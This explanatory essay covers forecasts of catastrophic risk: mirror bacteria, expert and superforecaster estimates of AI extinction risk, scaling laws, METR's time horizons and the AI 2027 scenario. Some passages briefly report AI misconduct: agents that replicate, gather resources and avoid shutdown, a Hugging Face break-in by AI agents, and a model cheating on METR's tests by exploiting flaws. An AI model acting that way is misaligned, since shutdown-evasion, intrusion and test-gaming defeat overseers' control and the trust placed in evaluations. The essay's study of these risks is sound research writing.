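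That enormous difference hardly matters for most policy purposes, because even a 1 percent chance is far too high if the loss could be irreversible and the benefits are small. Adamala and colleagues say the benefits are small, because chemists can make mirror molecules without a mirror organism. The Government Office for Science is less sure, since chemists can't yet make some of the most promising molecules in quantity. Hardly anyone is arguing for making the organism itself, so this disagreement mainly affects how much of the research leading toward it to restrict.

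Control is weaker, though. A barrier that let ten K-12 bacteria escape instead of ten million was a great success, because the ten would soon die. If mirror bacteria can establish themselves in the wild, ten may be as bad as ten million. The only dependable control is not to create them, and unlike the 1974 halt, this restriction has no planned end. It is easy to keep while the work is extremely difficult and nobody is known to be trying. But the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects progress on mirror molecules to make the work cheaper and allow more people to attempt it, including people who wouldn't feel bound by a scientific consensus.

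Mirror bacteria also have no equivalent of the polyoma experiments. Rowe and Martin could make the organism people feared, give it to mice and see what happened. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror proteins and sugars, and the results might weaken or strengthen the warning, but they can't test a whole mirror bacterium unless somebody builds one.

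## Forecasters and AI experts on the risk of extinction

Because nobody can measure the chance of human extinction by experiment, researchers can instead ask well-informed people to estimate it and then look for evidence that would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has done this twice. In 2022 it held a large tournament for experts and superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. In 2023 it paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work out why they disagreed.

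### The tournament of 2022

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose forecasts prove accurate. This works badly for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because forecasters would have to wait most of a century for their rewards, and nobody would be alive to receive them if extinction occurred. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments don't suit such risks, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

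The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore rewarded explanation and persuasion as well as accuracy. It ran from June to October 2022 and put 172 questions to 169 participants, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The answers to some questions would be known within a few years, and others not until 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

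In the tournament described in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe, roughly the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent and 2.13 percent. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. Opinions converged very little as the tournament went on.

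Rational people who share their evidence for months should move closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the participants' failure to do so less puzzling if they were mostly looking to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no embarrassing result was due for decades. They report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between near and distant forecasts could also be sincere, since someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it far surpasses people would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Their mistake about other people's views is harder to explain away.

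Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to arguments about AI and extinction, and had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months that also covered a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next study partly to test such complaints.

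### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the one on AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

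The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The skeptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organizations including DeepMind.

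| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. One of the three went from 60 percent to 30 percent. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so the group's mean fell while its median rose.

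The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, which would leave billions of survivors, the median answer was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent in the skeptical group.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have engaged with or understood each other's arguments. They might have had different expectations for the years to 2030, or for the longer term. Their outlooks might also have differed in ways that went beyond AI.

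Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a survey afterward, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The skeptics knew that the concerned participants thought AI systems with almost any goal might seek resources and resist being turned off, and the concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing every last person would be very hard. The report calls this moderate evidence in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because people can summarize an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and a few participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them.

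Other adversarial collaborations have also left some participants' beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Many of those scholars had also run new studies together, while the 22 people in the AI project relied mostly on each other's arguments.

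### How to measure the value of an answer

To find out whether different expectations for 2030 explained the disagreement, the institute measured the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast of something else.

Let *U* be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and let *C* be a "yes" to some question with an answer due by 2030. If a forecaster's probability of *U* moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is

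*K*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as *q* moves away from *p*. The logarithms, which are to base 10 here, give weight to proportional changes, so that a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for more than it would if the measure used simple differences. The value of information is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

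VOI = P(*C*) × *K*(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *K*(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)).

Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25 percent and considers a question with a 20 percent chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent, and a no would raise it to 29.7 percent. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.244 to the same person, so the question provides about 5 percent of that value.

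A second example is a skeptic who starts at 1 percent and would move to 3.37 percent after a yes, which again has a 20 percent chance, or to 0.41 percent after a no. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0076 + 0.8 × 0.00098, or about 0.0023. The oracle would be worth only 0.0243 to someone already so confident, so this question is worth about 9.5 percent as much. Rosenberg and colleagues chose both examples to match the median participant's single most informative question. In each group, the median participant's best question would therefore resolve only 5 to 10 percent of their uncertainty, and at least half the group had a question at least that informative.

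In both examples, the two possible new estimates, weighted by probability, average out to the old one. For the concerned forecaster, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. They must, because anyone who expects on balance to become more worried should be more worried already. During the project, one skeptic told the others that there was perhaps an even chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that the current forecast must therefore be too low and multiplied it by ten.

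The same rule limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance of ever going above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already contributes the full 0.1 percent. The skeptics' small expected changes are therefore partly due to arithmetic and don't show that they were stubborn.

### What each group said would change its estimate

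Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for informative questions. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took people about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. The table lists some of the most informative or dramatic questions. Before participants learned any answers, the median forecast was 25 percent among the concerned and 0.10 percent among the skeptics.

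| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptical: chance of event | Skeptical: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.00% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.00% |
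| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to kill everyone will very probably exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI heavily influences a democratic election without anyone directing it to | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1.00% |
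| AI causes two disasters within three years, the second much larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.30% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |

Many skeptics doubted that AI would seek power or that anything could kill every human within a few decades, so they would revise their estimates of the risk if an AI surprised its developers or lethal technology advanced. The concerned participants already expected AI to have dangerous abilities and were mainly unsure whether people would learn to control them. A sound theory of how to align AI would reduce their estimate by more than 90% but leave the median skeptic's unchanged.

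For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would ignore a change of mind among those researchers. The concerned group would pay some attention to superforecasters, but much less than to alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants meant that people they trust would probably have seen good evidence if they changed their minds. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

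Several popular topics had almost no bearing on estimates of the risk. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew 4 percent a year, if AI wrote successful apps and academic reviews, or if a law required AI to be tested before release. Progress in mathematics mattered little too. The median concerned participant gave a 10 percent chance, and the median skeptic 20 percent, that AI would solve one of a short list of famous open problems by 2030. They said that if it did, their median estimates of the risk would be 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics.

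### The question most likely to narrow the gap

News can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The institute therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between them. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is *D* = *K*(*a*, *b*) + *K*(*b*, *a*), and

VOD = *D* now − [*w* × *D* after a yes + (1 − *w*) × *D* after a no].

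The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes, calculated by converting both to odds, taking the square root of their product, and converting back to a probability. The answer should bring the two people closer together if the result is positive and drive them apart if it is negative.

The institute calculated this for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best shared question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. It was the most helpful question for 49 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, and no other question was the most helpful for more than seven.

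Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for a typical pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a yes a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5 percent, which makes *w* about 22 percent. Their disagreement is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a yes or 0.401 after a no. The weighted average is about 0.466, a little over 5 percent less than now. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The report gives 21.5, apparently because it took the 5 percent straight off the gap.)

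Even this modest convergence depends on the compromise weight. By Yael's own odds, the gap will stay at 22.7 points on average, because she doesn't expect her estimate to move in either direction. By Blake's odds, it will average 20.9 points, because he expects a no and knows that a no would reassure her. A yes would push them further apart, so any convergence would come from Yael worrying less if years pass without the evidence she fears. The median skeptic would react to a yes much more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate tenfold from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave a yes only a 1 percent chance.

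The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes answer would mean. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner. Others would be less worried because a test had caught the danger and governments might respond. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raises similar issues, although a yes answer requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

Other news would probably widen the gap. The question likely to widen it most was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Learning the answer should increase a typical pair's disagreement by about 10 percent, because both people think a yes is unlikely, and a no would make the concerned one more worried without changing the skeptic's view.

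Judging by any single question, different expectations for 2030 therefore explain only a small part of the dispute. The institute didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, which might change their views much more than one would. Someone could also find a question that explains more of the dispute.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups differed much less when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over a longer period. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

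| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is the median answer to a separate question. The concerned group expected any disaster to come this century, while the skeptics thought the danger was spread over many centuries. Both groups thought AI would probably be better than humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 percent for the concerned group and 90 percent for the skeptics.

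The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about what would happen afterward. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics argued that people would remain essential for the last few percent of tasks, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20 percent chance, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group.

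This is good evidence that long-term expectations drive much of the disagreement, but the similar totals of 40 and 30 percent make the groups look closer than they are. The skeptics gave each route to extinction by 2100 a median of no more than 0.03 percent, so nearly all of their 7.6 percent refers to disasters that people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity this century. The question about AI replacing humans is also ambiguous. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether it covered cases that are not takeovers in the ordinary sense, such as people following the advice of AI systems that truly serve their interests, or gradually turning themselves into AI.

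The difference in timing matters a great deal to the wider dispute about progress. If dangerous AI is four centuries away, people can build weaker systems first, see what goes wrong and correct it, as they did with smog. They have to get more things right in advance if it is two decades away.

### Theory, the pace of change and society's response

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events. Several said that humanity would die out only if many separate things went wrong, while the concerned participants said that its survival depended on many separate things going right.

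The choice between these two starting points can produce almost the entire gap. If extinction requires five independent steps and each has a 25 percent chance, the risk is 0.25^5, or about 0.1 percent. If survival requires five independent successes and each has a 95 percent chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. Both calculations wrongly assume that the steps are independent. An AI capable enough to escape control would probably also be good at the later steps toward extinction, so the first figure is too low. The second is too high, because a society careful enough to achieve one safeguard would probably achieve others.

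The groups also compared AI with different parts of history. Skeptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that people tend to overestimate how quickly they will adopt a new technology. Concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9 to 17.5 percent after learning that the record of such extinctions was less bleak than expected.

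Faster change wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement, though. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. The lowest forecast from the concerned group, 15 percent, was above the highest from the skeptics, 11.2 percent. But when asked what such growth would mean, ten of the 22 participants said it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others that people had managed to control it.

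Skeptics expected AI to cause visible trouble before it became deadly, and expected people to respond by restricting it or shutting it down. Concerned participants replied that companies and governments have strong incentives to keep going, and that AI developers were already skipping simple precautions. Yet it was the concerned participants who became less worried when politicians began to take notice in the spring of 2023.

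Like Crawford in 2021, the skeptics had doubts about predicting the distant future, but unlike him, they believed that people would keep AI under control. Much of their confidence came from that belief, and an estimate of 0.1 percent is a confident prediction. Anyone who thinks, as Crawford did then, that our ability to control future risks is too low lacks one of the main reasons for such a small estimate. For the skeptic who ended at one in a million, the chance that the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues warned about, is probably far larger than the estimate.

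Some skeptics who gave low estimates still took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity. Some critics of AI forecasting would leave such probabilities out of policy altogether.

### How far to trust the answers of 22 people

The institute chose these participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20 percent and 0.12 percent doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The selection may also have made agreement less likely, because the skeptics had already spent months in the tournament and put the risk below 1 percent, and anyone the arguments had persuaded would not have qualified as a skeptic. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and recommended many of the concerned participants. Another funder might have suggested people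 with different worries.

In a group of 11, one or two people can change a ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original members, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group. The skeptics' top question, about superforecasters changing their minds, ranked above each of the others in only about three quarters of the draws, and the order of most of their other questions was largely due to chance.

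People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37 percent. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median answer was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent, perhaps because some people pictured an AI out of control and others pictured a frightened world taking action. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several soon lowered their estimates because of policy. The stated cruxes are the best direct evidence of what would move each side, but they are untested forecasts.

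### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the ability to answer questions about long texts.

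| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert had expected the Olympiad result in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the results all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If they count as one piece of evidence, the Olympiad question alone favors the experts by a little under 4 to 1. The right ratio is probably between these two.

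Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only about AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

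Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. They would do just as well in the years before a sudden catastrophe, so their success is weak evidence that no catastrophe is coming.

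The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had distinctive views about extinction. It found no significant link, and the correlations were all close to zero, so it is hard to settle the dispute by trusting whoever has the better record. The finding doesn't fully rule out a link for AI, because the accuracy scores combined AI with climate, energy and weapons, and participants who understood AI well might have lost points on questions about hydrogen. The finding also doesn't show who forecasts better over 80 years, since accuracy over three years may have little to do with accuracy over 80.

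More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will resolve at about the same time, and the institute will then be able to compare how participants changed their estimates with how they had said they would.

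## Forecasts of AI capabilities compared with what happened

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI, but by then researchers had been predicting one property of AI models, their loss, quite accurately for years. A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it guesses, and is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added a minimum loss to the curve, because no model can predict exactly what people will write next.

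With *C* for the computing power and *E* for the floor, the loss follows a power law:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*a*).

Suppose *E* is 1.7, *a* is 0.15 (close to what Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply), and a model has a loss of 2.70, which is 1.00 above the floor. Ten times as much computing power multiplies that 1.00 by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so the loss falls to 2.41. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.20 and then 2.05. Developers can fit the curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss this way, using models that needed at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

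The loss is an average over every kind of text, so it is a poor measure of any one skill. If one token in 10,000 completes a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to zero as it learns arithmetic, its overall loss falls by only 0.0005, which is too small to notice on the loss curve.

### Sudden abilities and scoring methods

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared like this, a developer could test one model for them, find none, and be unprepared when a larger model had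 them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring method. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only for an answer that is exactly right. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*^10. As *p* rises from 60 to 80 to 95 percent, the score rises from 0.6 to 11 to 60 percent, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT-3 models' scores improved gradually.

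This explains a lot, but it is of limited help in forecasting danger. If a harmful project needs ten correct steps and fails when any of them goes wrong, the harsh scoring rule is the right one. Small errors in forecasting *p* also become large errors in the predicted score, since a *p* of 90 percent gives a score of 35 percent and a *p* of 95 percent gives 60 percent. Someone also has to think of the skill and design a test with partial credit before models acquire it.

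Researchers still can't predict many individual skills from scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published results on particular tasks and found predictable improvement only 39 percent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace part of the difficulty on multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent will choose it if the other three options have 20 percent each, but not if one of them has 45. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model will divide probability among the wrong answers as well as how much it will give the right one.

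Some rare harmful behaviors are more predictable, because small tests can be used to estimate the risk of them at a much larger scale. A behavior that occurs once in a million requests probably won't show up in a test of 1,000, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce it about 100 times daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test request would produce a harmful response, even when that probability was too small to detect by repeating the request a few times. The largest of these probabilities increase in a regular way as testers add requests, so the team could extrapolate to many more requests than it had tested. This worked for behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the test. However, testers must already have identified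 the behavior, and real users must make roughly the same kinds of requests as the testers did. The method also applies only to an existing model, so it can't be used to predict what the next one will do.

### METR's time horizons

The testing organization METR measures AI progress by the time people need to complete the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's own working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

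In the simplest curve of this kind, the odds of success are *h*/*t*, where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *t* is how long a person needs for the task. An agent with a horizon of 8 hours has even odds on an 8-hour task. On a 2-hour task its odds are 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance of success, and on a 32-hour task it succeeds only 20 percent of the time. It is 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

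The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. It reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The faster rate was the better guide, since Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year instead of a little over threefold. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

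Long tasks are expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting flaws in the tests or breaking their rules, more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. METR believes the wording of a test's instructions can affect how often models cheat, which makes it harder to predict how often they will cheat elsewhere.

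The tasks are also much tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and an automatic check of the result, and the people METR timed had about as little background knowledge as a new employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added longer, more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

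Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, he reconstructed a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

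Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If one task in six were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 96 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On the simple curve above, this would make its 80 percent horizon six times shorter, so impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. The two measures are compatible. METR's trend is a fair guide to what AI can do when the problem is clear and a computer can check the answer, and Naam's comparison is a reason not to apply that trend to other kinds of tasks.

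### Benjamin Todd's review and the AI 2027 scenario

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026, a score he hadn't expected until about 2030, although he was more optimistic about AI's progress than most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

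The biggest surprise was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. He assumed a pace of improvement about halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, although going from 2 to 4 percent on a test can take as much progress as going from 10 to 20. The FrontierMath scores illustrate both problems. Epoch AI gives the best score at the end of 2024 as 2 percent, or 24 percent counting o3, which OpenAI announced that December, and the best at the end of 2025 as 40.7 percent. Starting from 2 percent, the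 odds of solving a problem grew about 34-fold in 2025. Nine more months at that rate would have brought the score to 91 percent, very close to what happened. Starting from 24 percent, the odds only doubled, and the same method gives 55 percent, so including or leaving out o3 changes the forecast by 36 points.

Epoch AI found that median forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025, made about a year in advance, were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right, but forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, were 20 points too low. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, has a more mixed record. Its predictions page lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses for 2018 to 2025, but a hit rate means little without some measure of how hard the questions were.

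In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, an unusually detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the quantities it could measure had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Todd cites a later grading in which the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

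Some of the group's forecasts were too low and others too high. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the group had predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. The group had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged that the actual lead was two months at most.

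The group used the grades to adjust its dates. In the scenario, the final leap to superintelligence takes place about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then chose a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

Extending the timeline in this way assumes that the later parts of the scenario are as sound as the early ones, which the grades can't show. The group reported that the time horizon at 80 percent success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from its model (and only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph it originally published, which contained an error). The central forecast reaches three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Even the 26.7 hours that Naam reconstructed for September would have to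 double more than twice in four months to reach 120. Because the forecast curves upward so steeply, a match with its early part is little evidence for the rest.

### Expert timelines and the wording of questions

Experts give much later dates when the question concerns AI that can do nearly all office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute asked whether most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster said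 2047.

Because of that "if", an expert with the median answers gives only a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) of general intelligence by 2050, and wouldn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

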